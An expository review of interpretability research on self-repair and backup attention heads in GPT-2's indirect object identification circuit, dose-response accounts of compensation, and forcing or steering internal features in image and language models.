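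The backup name movers copy names in ordinary text even when all the name movers are intact, so copying seems to be part of their normal work. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the backups began copying names on the indirect object identification (IOI) task too. They also found heads that respond to their own output. When they added three times the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium to the stream that the head reads, its direct effect fell, as one would expect if its output signalled that the task was already done.

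But other heads reinforced themselves when given their own output, and some did both. Previous token heads and induction heads also don't seem to be repaired, though Rushing and Nanda describe that observation as anecdotal. Perhaps only some jobs can be done by more than one head.

### Conditional co-ablation

Self-repair measures how much of the damage disappears, but it doesn't identify the components that make up for it. Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation to find them. The experimenter supplies a set $S$ of primary components, such as the three name movers. The method then removes every other head $u$ twice, once with $S$ in place and once without it, and scores the head by how much its effect grows:

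$$\text{score}(u)=\mathcal{E}\big(z_S-z_{S\cup u}\big)-\mathcal{E}\big(z_\varnothing-z_u\big)$$

Here $z_R$ stands for the logits after removing the components in $R$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change $v$ in the logits:

$$\mathcal{E}(v)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i\,(v_i-\bar v)^2\Big],\qquad \bar v=\sum_i p_i v_i$$

The weights $p_i$ are the intact model's probabilities, so $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit change across the vocabulary, averaged over prompts. If the logit of "Mary" falls by 2, the other logits don't change and "Mary" had a probability of 50%, then $\mathcal{E}=0.5\times0.5\times2^2=1$. If all the logits fall by 2, $\mathcal{E}$ is zero, as it should be, because the probabilities haven't changed. The measure uses the whole output distribution and can be computed without knowing which answer is correct.

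Subtracting the effect in the intact model matters because a head may be important for reasons unrelated to $S$. Such a head has a large effect both times, and the two effects cancel.

Gong and colleagues use a small construction to prove that a backup and an irrelevant component can look identical in the intact model. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary component is present and 0 once it is gone. A backup $b$ and an irrelevant component $n$ both have an activation of 1, and the support for the right answer is

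$$q+(1-q)\,a_b$$

where $a_b$ is the backup's activation. The irrelevant component doesn't appear in the formula at all.

| Components removed | Support for the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Backup | 1 |
| Irrelevant component | 1 |
| Primary | 1 |
| Primary and backup | 0 |
| Primary and irrelevant component | 1 |

In the intact model $1-q=0$, so the two also have the same derivative, and they differ only in the last two rows. This backup's activation is 1 throughout, but the primary component, when present, prevents it from reaching the output.

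The proof applies only to measurements of each component by itself, not to comparisons between components, such as whether two heads tend to be active on the same prompts.

Gong and colleagues also show that the conditional test can detect interactions that tests of pairs miss. Removing $S$ changes a head's effect by exactly the sum of all its interactions with members of $S$, in pairs, triples and larger groups. If three heads can each do a job alone, tests of pairs miss them because removing any two leaves the third to do it. But if the experimenter chooses two of them as $S$, removing the third as well destroys the answer. Scoring all 144 heads of GPT-2 small took about six seconds, and scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes.

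### What removing the name movers and their backups costs

Gong and colleagues measured the loss in logit difference on IOI prompts built from a single sentence template. The intact model scored 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of the effects of removing each alone | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the backups reduces performance by 0.30 when the name movers are in place and by 1.02 when the name movers have already been removed. For random sets of the same size, the combined effect of removal did not similarly exceed the sum of the separate effects.

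Ordinary redundancy can also hide a component's influence, but it leaves a different pattern. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) gives a construction in which no component changes its output when another is removed. One version has three components and a constant of 0.5. Each component contributes +1 on a "Mary" prompt and −0.5 on a "John" prompt, and the sign of the total decides the answer.

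| Intervention | "Mary" prompt | "John" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | −1 |
| One component removed | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| One component patched from the "Mary" prompt | | 0.5 |
| All three removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing any one component leaves both answers correct, yet patching any one changes "John" to "Mary". With all three removed, the network gives the same output on both prompts and answers "Mary". Each removal moves the total on the "John" prompt by 0.5, however many other components are missing, so the effects add. An experimenter who counted only correct answers might miss this and conclude that a backup had taken over after the first removal. On the IOI task the effects don't add, so some heads' effects do depend on whether the name movers are present.

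Splitting the logit difference by where it comes from shows which heads those are. Each figure below is a group's total direct contribution.

| Heads | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The listed backups triple their contribution, as the standby view predicts. Head 10.6, for example, rises from 0.07 to 0.21. But the other 133 heads together supply just as much of the compensation. They include the two negative name movers, which may only be pushing less strongly towards the wrong name.

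The eight backup heads aren't strictly dormant. Removing one of them from the intact model lowers performance by 0.046 on average. This drop grew to 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102 as Gong and colleagues removed one, two and then three name movers. It grew just as steadily when they reduced the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter. The size of the backups' outputs grew by only 15%. These results look more like a gradual shift of work between heads than dormant backups switching on.

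A backup's position also limits how it can respond to the removal. All eight backups are in layers 9 to 11, and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10. A head in layer 9 reads the residual stream before any name mover has written to it, so removing the name movers can't change its output. If such a head's measured effect grows, the cause must be downstream, in the normalisation or a later component.

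### How well the method finds the backups

Gong and colleagues checked whether the score ranks the eight listed backups above the other 133 heads. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133. A random ranking scores 0.5.

| Ranking by | Name movers removed? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head alone | No | 0.603 |
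| Best gradient-based attribution score | No | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head | Yes | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | Both states compared | 0.941 |
| Growth in the gradient-based score | Both states compared | 0.938 |
| Tendency to be active along with the name movers | No | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | No | 0.96 |

Most of the gain comes from comparing the two states, since gradients do almost as well when compared in the same way. The last two rows count against the claim that backups are invisible until something breaks, because both rankings come from the intact model and find the backups about as well as conditional co-ablation does. Neither ranking contradicts the proof, since one compares heads with one another and the other relies on knowing what a name mover attends to. But they show that a researcher who understands the primary heads can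 often guess the backups without removing anything.

Part of their success comes from favouring late layers, since every backup is in the last three. Among heads in those layers only, conditional co-ablation still scores 0.909, while the other two fall to 0.776 and 0.788.

The AUC makes every method here look better than it is, because there are so few backups to find. Four of conditional co-ablation's top eight heads are on the list of backups, and about six of its top twenty. Some of the other heads may be backups that the list omits.

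The evaluation may also be circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers and seeing which heads gained. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list using only the intact model. They chose heads that attend to the right name and have weights suited to copying it, but contribute little. This gave five heads, three of them on the original list. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on the new list, compared with 0.444 for removing heads one at a time.

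### Controls on the recovery

The ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on the size of the disturbance. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those most like the name movers in the damage they caused, the size of the change in the logits, and depth. When they used the 16 best matches as the primary set, the AUC was about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. This dependence also makes the method sensitive to mistakes in the primary set. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

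Freezing the normalisation divisors at their values from the intact model tests Rushing and Nanda's first mechanism, rescaling. With the divisors frozen, the AUC for ranking backups above other heads rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept about 81% of their growth, while the average growth of other heads fell from around zero to below zero. Rescaling had therefore added noise to the ranking but had not created the result.

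Neither control shows that the heads actually hold up the answer. For that, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held eight other heads at the outputs they had in the intact model, so that those heads couldn't respond. The further loss in logit difference was:

| Heads held at their intact outputs | Further loss | Listed backups among them |
|---|---|---|
| The eight listed backups | 0.57 | 8 |
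| Top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.90 | 4 |
| Top eight by joint activity with the name movers | 1.97 | 3 |
| Top eight by the gradient-based score | 1.36 | 0 |
| Eight random heads | 0.27 (standard deviation 0.37) | 0.25 on average |

The backups' response to the removal of the name movers clearly matters. But the largest losses come from sets with few or no listed backups, so a large loss can't show that a set consists of backups. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this and add a stricter test of whether removing a chosen set along with the name movers has the same effects as removing the listed backups with them. On average, the logit difference was off by 0.99 for their set, compared with 1.24 for random heads. They call this a close match, which seems generous. The full probability distribution matched better, with a KL divergence of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

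Adding their eight heads to a circuit without backups also made the circuit behave more like the full model. Without any backups, the circuit's response to losing the name movers differed from the model's by 0.47 in logit difference. The gap fell to 0.24 with their eight heads and to 0.30 with the listed backups.

### Other tasks and other models

A list of known backups exists only for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, so tests elsewhere need another standard. Gong and colleagues used the freezing experiment, one head at a time. They removed the primary set, held a head at its output from the intact model, and counted the extra loss as the repair that head provides. They compared this repair with the co-ablation score for four primary sets (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads), each with three kinds of prompt.

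The two agreed in direction in 11 of the 12 cases, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.12. The correlation was about 0.20 for name movers and 0.19 for induction heads, and close to zero for S-inhibition heads (0.07) and duplicate token heads (0.03).

For eight models outside the GPT-2 family, they used a simpler task, in which a random sequence of tokens appears twice and the model has to predict the second copy. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads, then the ten heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest. In all eight models, removing these ten heads did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing ten random heads instead.

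This is weaker support for backups than it appears, because any method that finds important heads can do well on the test, whether or not their importance grew after the first removal. The best gradient-based score, computed on the intact model, did about as well as conditional co-ablation, with an average factor of 6.9 against 6.7. In three of the eight models, removing the next ten induction heads did more damage than removing the co-ablation set.

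### A search that found no backup circuit

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for a backup and found none. They studied whether models predict a person or a thing as the next word. "The victim was examined by the" calls for a word like "doctor", while "The victim was blinded by the" calls for something like "explosion". In GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, they used a gradient-based method to rank the connections between components, then took the smallest circuit that restored 85% of the preference.

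They then deleted that circuit and ran the search again on what was left. The best new circuit restored less than 0.05% of the preference in every model. When they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked connections, the best new circuit restored between 1.6% and 5.6%.

Punzo and colleagues caution that this doesn't exclude every form of redundancy. A backup might show up with a different measure or other sentences, or it might be spread over far more connections than a compact circuit contains. Another of their results counts against such a widely spread backup, at least for the top 20 connections. When they ablated only those and left the rest of the model intact, at most 5.6% of the preference remained, so the other connections together didn't make up for the loss on these prompts.

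Two features of the experiment may explain why its results differed so much from the IOI results. Punzo and colleagues ablated a connection by giving it the activation from the opposite sentence. The connection then carried evidence for a thing instead of a person, and a component that responds to a missing signal might not respond to a contrary one. The ablation also came early in the network. The connection from the input to the first MLP is among the highest-ranked, and if the information is lost there, a backup near the output cannot use it.

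The IOI circuit shows a similar contrast between early and late stages. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, removing the name movers at the end of the circuit reduced performance by 0.28, compared with about 1.3 for removing the induction heads or the S-inhibition heads that supply them.

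## The view that nothing switches on and the compensation was already there

Some heads that reduce the effect of ablating the name movers were already pushing towards the wrong name in the intact model. They push less once the name movers are gone, so they are not backups. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works like this. On their account, later components already oppose the main signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength, and ablation only reduces that opposition.

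### Copy suppression

A precursor to this idea appears in *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), a study of one head, negative name mover 10.7 in GPT-2 small. The study found that this head does much the same job across ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love" because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more probable.

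An experiment tested how much of the head's work this describes by removing everything else the head does. The reduced head could only lower the logits of words it attended to, and only for the 5% of context words that the model was already predicting most strongly. It still reproduced 76.9% of the full head's effect, measured by KL divergence against mean ablation.

On the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and suppresses it. Removing the name movers leaves less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after the removal, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total gain.

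The backup heads seemed to work differently. They had no large negative contribution beforehand and began to help afterwards. McDougall and colleagues worked out from the weights that when a name mover copies a name, it makes the negative heads attend to that name more and the backup heads less. They concluded that self-repair has several mechanisms, whereas Ahmad and colleagues claim that one rule covers both kinds of head.

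### The dose axis

Removing a component gives a single measurement, which can't show whether another component switched on or had been responding all along. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary the main signal by degrees. They take two prompts, $x$ and $x'$, with opposite right answers, and record the activation $a$ of a core component, one that carries much of the answer. Replacing the activation on prompt $x$ with a value $v$ gives a dose of

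$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},\qquad m=\frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2},\qquad \Delta=a(x')-a(x)$$

The dose is +1 in the intact model and −1 when the core takes its value from the other prompt. At 0, the core's value is midway between these two and favours neither answer.

Suppose the core's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3. The usual replacements then give these doses:

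| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| The partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| The mean, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | −3 | +3 |

Zero ablation pushes the true statement well past full reversal and triples the false statement's own signal. The distortion grows as the two activations get closer, because the formula divides by their difference. For example, with activations of 4 and 3.5, zeroing gives the true statement a dose of −15.

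Mean ablation is gentler, but its dose still varies across prompt pairs. The median dose was almost exactly 0 for name movers 9.6 and 9.9, yet 40% of prompt pairs for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9 fell outside the range from −1 to +1. Resampling from a pool with equal numbers of both classes gives roughly equal chances of a dose near +1, which changes little, and a dose near −1.

### The nested intervention and the linear law

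Ahmad and colleagues measure a later component's contribution at each dose with two nested interventions. They set the core to the chosen dose on both prompts. In that altered model, they then replace the later component's activation with its value on the partner prompt and record how far the margin for the right answer falls. This fall, $E$, is the component's contribution at that dose. It is positive when the component supports the right answer and negative when it opposes it.

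Take a later unit $r$ that computes 3 minus the core's activation. It also gets +0.2 on true statements and −0.2 on false ones from some other source. Half of its activation is added to the score for "True" over "False". On the true statement:

| Dose | $r$ on the true statement | $r$ on the false statement | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 1.2 |

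The unit opposes the right answer in the intact model and supports it after the reversal. Someone who saw only those two rows might conclude that it had taken over a new job, but its formula is the same throughout. The three contributions lie on the line $E=0.2-\lambda$, which is an instance of the law that Ahmad and colleagues propose:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ reflects what reaches the component by routes other than the core, and it can differ between true and false statements. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures the component's coupling to the core. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay, which reinforces the core.

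### Evidence from four models

The main test used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model judged whether statements were true or false, and each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The core was one or two neurons in each model. Reversing them cut the model's total margin for the right answers by 53–57%.

Ahmad and colleagues picked the later directions from the weights alone, looking for ones that strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" or "fake". One counterweight from each model shows the range of effects, with contributions summed over true and false statements:

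| Model | Intact model (+1) | Full reversal (−1) | Dose −7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.10 | +0.04 | +0.25 |
| Gemma | −2.1 | +1.1 | +3.9 |
| Qwen | −5.7 | −1.0 | +8.7 |
| Mistral | −1.5 | +0.1 | +3.2 |

Rescaling by the final normalisation can't explain these results, because multiplying a contribution by a positive number never changes its sign. In the directions that Ahmad and colleagues checked, rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change. The effects differ greatly in size. Llama's total margin is 7.8, so its counterweight makes very little difference to the answer. Qwen's counterweight has a large effect even in the intact model, but it supports the right answer only at doses beyond full reversal, which no natural input produces.

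Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses flattened and the law failed.

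The size of a direction's slope also correlated with how closely its input weights aligned with the core's output, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This suggests that the slopes reflect the trained network rather than the procedure. But it isn't evidence against a switch, because ablation doesn't change the weights, and a switch would also have to receive the core's output through existing connections. The alignment score also doesn't predict the slope's sign, and it correlates with a direction's effect in the intact model about as strongly as with the slope's size.

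### The same test on the IOI heads

IOI is a fairer test in one respect, because other researchers had already chosen the heads. Ahmad and colleagues used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and paired each prompt with a copy that had the two names swapped. Ten of the circuit's heads are in layers after the core, where they can respond to changes in it.

Seven of the ten followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.886, seven times the next largest. Five of the others were heads that Ahmad and colleagues list as backups, with slopes between −0.127 and −0.018.

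Negative name mover 11.10 was an exception because its response was curved. It reads the core largely through head 10.7, and when the experimenters included 10.7 in the swap, the response of 11.10 became a straight line. The other two exceptions, backups 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes too small to distinguish from zero.

The number of heads with reliable slopes depends on the source of the value that replaces a later head's activation. In these results, the value came from an ordinary run on the partner prompt. When it came from a run with the core at the matching dose, as in the true-or-false task, all ten heads had reliable slopes, but the lines predicted new doses less accurately.

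### Whether a straight line rules out a switch

A standing gain should respond as soon as the core's signal weakens, whereas a switch should stay at its resting value until the signal falls to some threshold, and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues take the straight lines as evidence for the standing gain, but they tested too few doses to rule out every switch.

Two invented components each contribute nothing in the intact model and 1.5 at full reversal. One's contribution rises steadily as the dose falls, while the other's stays at zero until the dose drops to +½. The last column gives the result of fitting a line to each component's contributions at switch values of +1, 0 and −1, as in the main experiment.

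| Dose | Standing gain | Switch | Line fitted to the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |
| +½ | 0.38 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| −½ | 1.13 | 1 | 1.04 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.42 |

At the two new doses, the line explains about 83% of the switch's variance, which is within the range that Ahmad and colleagues report for real directions. The switch's curved term is a third of its slope, so it would also pass their test for IOI heads, in which a response counts as linear if its curved term is no larger than its slope.

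Some of Ahmad and colleagues' individual results are better than this. The line misses the invented switch by 19% of its range at +½. For the four directions they feature, the largest miss at either half dose was 1.4% to 2.4% of the range in three models and 7.2% in Gemma. Those four look like standing gains, at least on average. Across the whole set the median miss was 9%, and the switch's two misses average 11%, so the overall figures could hide many switches.

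Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a quadratic curve predicts the new doses much better than a line. They call the bend small partly because adding a curved term barely changes the slope. This is weak evidence, because when the doses are evenly spaced around zero and equally weighted, a curved term can't change the slope, however sharp the bend. The switch in the table has a slope of −0.75 with or without the curved term.

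Averaging can also make abrupt switching look linear, because each fit combines hundreds of prompt pairs. Suppose a head jumps from 0 to 1 on every prompt, but at a threshold that varies evenly between +1 and −1 from prompt to prompt. Its average contribution is 0.25 at +½, 0.5 at 0 and 0.75 at −½, which is a perfectly straight line.

Two other studies of the IOI heads also found gradual change. Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved a head's activation step by step from its clean value to its value on the other prompt. For six heads with different roles, the interaction effect grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' importance grew steadily as they turned down the name movers. Both results are averages too, so they make a single shared threshold unlikely but don't rule out thresholds that vary.

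### A backup with almost no effect in the intact model

A component can follow the linear law and still do nothing measurable in the intact model. One neuron in Mistral has a constant of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so its predicted contribution is 0.002 in the intact model, 0.095 at the midpoint and 0.188 at full reversal. Anyone who removed it from the intact model would call it dormant, but Ahmad and colleagues count it as a counterweight whose opposition happens to cancel its support.

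Even the perfectly dormant backup in Gong and colleagues' proof fits this description. The support for the right answer in that proof is $q+(1-q)a_b$, with $a_b=1$. If the primary component's presence $q$ can take values between 1 and 0, removing the backup lowers this support by $1-q$, which grows linearly from zero as $q$ falls from 1.

The claim that compensating components "already oppose" the main signal therefore combines two statements. The first is that the component's dependence on the core exists before anyone intervenes, which the evidence supports fairly well. The second is that the component pushes against the right answer in the intact model. This is true of head 10.7 and many of the true-or-false directions, but not of the IOI backups as a group, because removing one from the intact model slightly lowers performance. Their negative slope means only that they help more as the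 name movers weaken.

Varying the dose may also miss the signal that a job is done, which Rushing and Nanda suggest keeps backups inactive. In an IOI pair, the name movers copy a name on both prompts, so a signal that copying is complete would be the same on both. Changing the dose alters only what differs between the prompts, so this signal would remain even at dose 0. A backup that activates only when the signal disappears would stay inactive at every dose.

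McDougall and colleagues found some evidence that backups respond to more than the copied name. Removing the name movers changes the inputs to later heads. The researchers deleted the part of this change that directly raises or lowers the correct name's logit, and this made little difference to how most backup heads responded.

The 81 directions are not a random sample, so it is unclear how common standing opposition is. In Qwen alone, Ahmad and colleagues marked 6,310 directions with vocabulary about truth or falsity but tested only 22. The core could not influence six of those. They acknowledge that the ratio of counterweights to relays is specific to the directions they selected. Apart from IOI, all the evidence comes from one task and one answer token.

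### A measurement that would separate the two views

A sharper test would start with components that have almost no effect in the intact model but gain one when the main heads are removed. Conditional co-ablation ranks components this way. The experimenter would lower the main signal from its intact level in small steps and record each component's contribution for each prompt. One series would change only what differs between paired prompts, and another would scale down the main heads' whole output, including any signal that the task is already done.

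The useful quantity is the slope near the intact model divided by the slope further down. A ratio near 1 would indicate a standing gain, and one near 0 a switch. Intermediate values are also likely, since most activation functions in language models bend gradually.

Strengthening the main signal would provide a second check. At a dose of +1.5, the Mistral neuron's line predicts a contribution of −0.045, so the neuron should begin to reduce support for the right answer, whereas a backup that is switched off should stay at zero. Ahmad and colleagues concede that a component that has almost no coupling in the intact model and activates only under ablation would be "genuine gating" and would falsify their conjecture. Their experiments don't rule out such a component.

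## The view that forcing a component reveals what a model can do

An experimenter can test a component that has no effect in the intact model by switching it on, without removing anything else. Researchers who favour this approach argue that ablation shows only what a network uses on the inputs studied, whereas forcing can show what it is able to do. The main objection is that forcing a component strongly enough might produce behaviour the network never computes by itself, as happens with unit C in the toy network.

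### Switching on the door units

One of the first cases was *GAN Dissection* (2019), in which Bau and colleagues studied networks that generate pictures of scenes such as churches and kitchens. They found units that tend to be active wherever a certain kind of object appears, such as a door. When they forced 20 door units to a high value at one location on a building, the network added a door there whose size and colour suited the building. Doing the same in the sky or on a tree had little or no effect.

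Forcing the units did not produce a door in every location, so later layers must have combined the units' activity with the surroundings. The units were also active in ordinary pictures with doors, so forcing did not give them an entirely new role. But in ordinary pictures, 20 units may never all have the same high value in one spot.

### Clamping, adding and scaling

Experimenters can clamp a component to a fixed value, add a chosen amount to it, or multiply its current value. In language models they often force features instead of neurons. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite an activation $h$ as a combination of a few directions out of many thousands:

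$$z=\phi(W_{enc}h+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat h=W_{dec}\,z+b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $z$ is one feature's value, and $\hat h$ is an imperfect reconstruction of the activation $h$. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compute $\hat h$ with and without the forced feature and add only the difference to $h$, which keeps the reconstruction error out of the model.

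The choice of method matters most when a feature is silent:

| Feature's value before | Clamped to 6 | 6 added | Multiplied by 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 | 6 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Scaling can't activate a silent feature, since any multiple of zero is zero. He and colleagues therefore add to the feature's input $a_k$, before the activation function $\phi$:

$$\tilde a_k=a_k+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}|a_k|$$

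If the input's average size is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 15, the push is 3. If $\phi$ sets negative numbers to zero, this push activates a feature whose input was −1 but not one whose input was −4.

Grant and colleagues cite a fifteenfold scaling from Lindsey and colleagues (2025). The values of $\alpha$ that He and colleagues used range from 15 to 70. These numbers aren't comparable, because one multiplies a feature's current value and the other multiplies its average. We can't tell from either whether the resulting value is abnormal, since a feature that is usually near zero may sometimes reach dozens of times its average on ordinary text.

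### Outputs that forcing produces before prompts do

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) forced an image generator at many points during its training. They trained it on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested whether it could draw a small blue one, a combination missing from the training set. They used a separate classifier to identify the colour and size of the results.

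They requested the small blue circle in three ways. The first was an ordinary prompt. The second was a latent intervention, which added or subtracted the component for a concept such as "blue" in the model's internal representation of the prompt. The third exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. The other two methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, but neither worked before then. Their early failure is a useful control, because a method that could create small blue circles by itself should have done so earlier.

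Park and colleagues found further evidence by taking the module that encodes the prompt from a fully trained model and putting it into earlier versions of the same model. Ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same point in training as the latent intervention. The rest of the network could therefore draw the circle from a signal that training had produced, but it had lacked a good enough encoding of the prompt.

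The gap between forcing and prompting can last much longer. A model trained on photographs of celebrities did not learn to produce women with hats from an ordinary prompt in two million training steps, but latent interventions made it produce them, with accuracy rising at around 500,000 steps.

Park and colleagues describe the difference as one between competence and performance, and compare the model to a bilingual person who usually speaks only one language. The comparison slightly overstates the model's ability, because the intervention supplied a signal that the model could not yet derive from the prompt. The experiment therefore shows what the later part of the network could do with that signal. In the hat example, the whole model never learned to do the task when prompted.

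### Features that start step-by-step reasoning

Language models usually solve arithmetic problems more accurately if the prompt tells them to reason step by step. He et al. looked for features that could have the same effect when the prompt asks for the answer alone. They compared feature values at the first generated token under the two kinds of prompt, using 1,000 training questions from GSM8K. They then forced the features that differed most, one at a time, and kept those that consistently helped.

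In the final tests, they forced the chosen features only while the model generated its first token. Accuracy on new GSM8K questions was as follows, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets:

| Model | Features forced | Direct prompt | Direct prompt with forcing | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
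| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10 | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

These are large effects for such a brief intervention. An example from Llama-3.1-8B suggests how forcing works. Without forcing, the most likely first tokens were answers or parts of answers, such as "$" and "16". Forcing made "Let", a common opening for a worked solution, the most likely first token. After writing "Let", the model may continue the solution as it would after any such opening. Making the model begin with "Let" without changing its activations would test this.

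In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that reasoning happens mainly in a model's internal states and counts experiments like this one as evidence. But Wang also points out that many such interventions change how much computation the model does, so the gain may come partly from the extra computation. When He and colleagues forced the feature in Llama-3.1-8B, the model generated about five times as many tokens.

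Answer length doesn't fully explain the changes in accuracy. He and colleagues also suppressed 25 features in Qwen3-4B while it followed a step-by-step prompt. Its answers grew slightly longer, from 421 to 479 tokens, yet accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%. But removing the contribution of 25 features at every token could damage many kinds of computation. The main experiments compare forcing with a push along the average activation difference between the two prompts, but not with an equally large change to other features.

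On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, forcing mostly failed to help. He and colleagues suggest that these questions depend less on multi-step reasoning, since step-by-step prompts didn't help either. A limit on answer length seems a more likely explanation. Under the step-by-step prompt, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, which suggests that a cap near 512 cut most of them off. Accuracy was 18.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In a separate test with a model trained for long reasoning, answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens, and forcing raised accuracy from 34.3% to 41.4%. The same cap may have lowered some of the step-by-step scores on GSM8K and made forcing look better by comparison.

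A natural prompt can produce the same worked solutions, so forcing did not give the model a new ability in this case. But the prompt may not work through the same feature. On 200 GSM8K questions, the peak value of Llama-3.1-8B's feature early in the answer averaged 0.10 under step-by-step prompts and 0.01 under direct ones. The correlation was only 0.14, though He and colleagues call the association strong. The standard deviation under step-by-step prompts was 0.41, four times the mean, so the feature was probably inactive or nearly so in most of those answers. The model therefore seems able to start reasoning without the feature, even though forcing it is enough to start the reasoning.

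### Injected concepts that the model doesn't report

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used concept injection, a method Jack Lindsey introduced in 2025. They forced a concept into a model and then asked the model whether it detected one. They found directions for nine concepts, including cats, love and programming, by comparing the model's activations on prompts that mention the concept with its activations on neutral prompts.

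They added one of these directions to layers 21–42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed a short exchange with fixed wording. A transformer stores information about earlier tokens for its attention heads to read, so traces of the direction remained there after they stopped adding it. They then asked the question and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

| Prompt | Without injection | With injection |
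|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| With a document explaining how a model could detect its earlier states | 0.8% | 39.9% |

An experimenter who only sampled answers to the plain question would conclude that the injection had no effect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at earlier layers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58–62 and then dropped sharply in the last two or three of the model's 64 layers.

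Random noise of the same size as the injected direction barely changed the answer. Injection shifted the answers to factual questions, such as whether water contains hydrogen, by at most 0.2 percentage points, but it shifted the answers to questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. Under some prompts, the answers to these questions shifted more than the answer to the question about injection.

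The model could often pick the injected concept from a list. With the best prompt, it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". A general disturbance therefore can't be the whole explanation. But if some trace of "death" remains in the stored record, it could make the model more likely to pick that word from the list. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this and don't claim that the model monitors its own states in any stronger sense.

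They did not train the model during the experiment, so the mechanism that leads from an injected concept to the word "yes" must already exist in its weights. They cite Macar and colleagues (2026), who studied another model and found features that produce "no" by default and other features that suppress them after an injection. Removing directions associated with refusal raised that model's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%.

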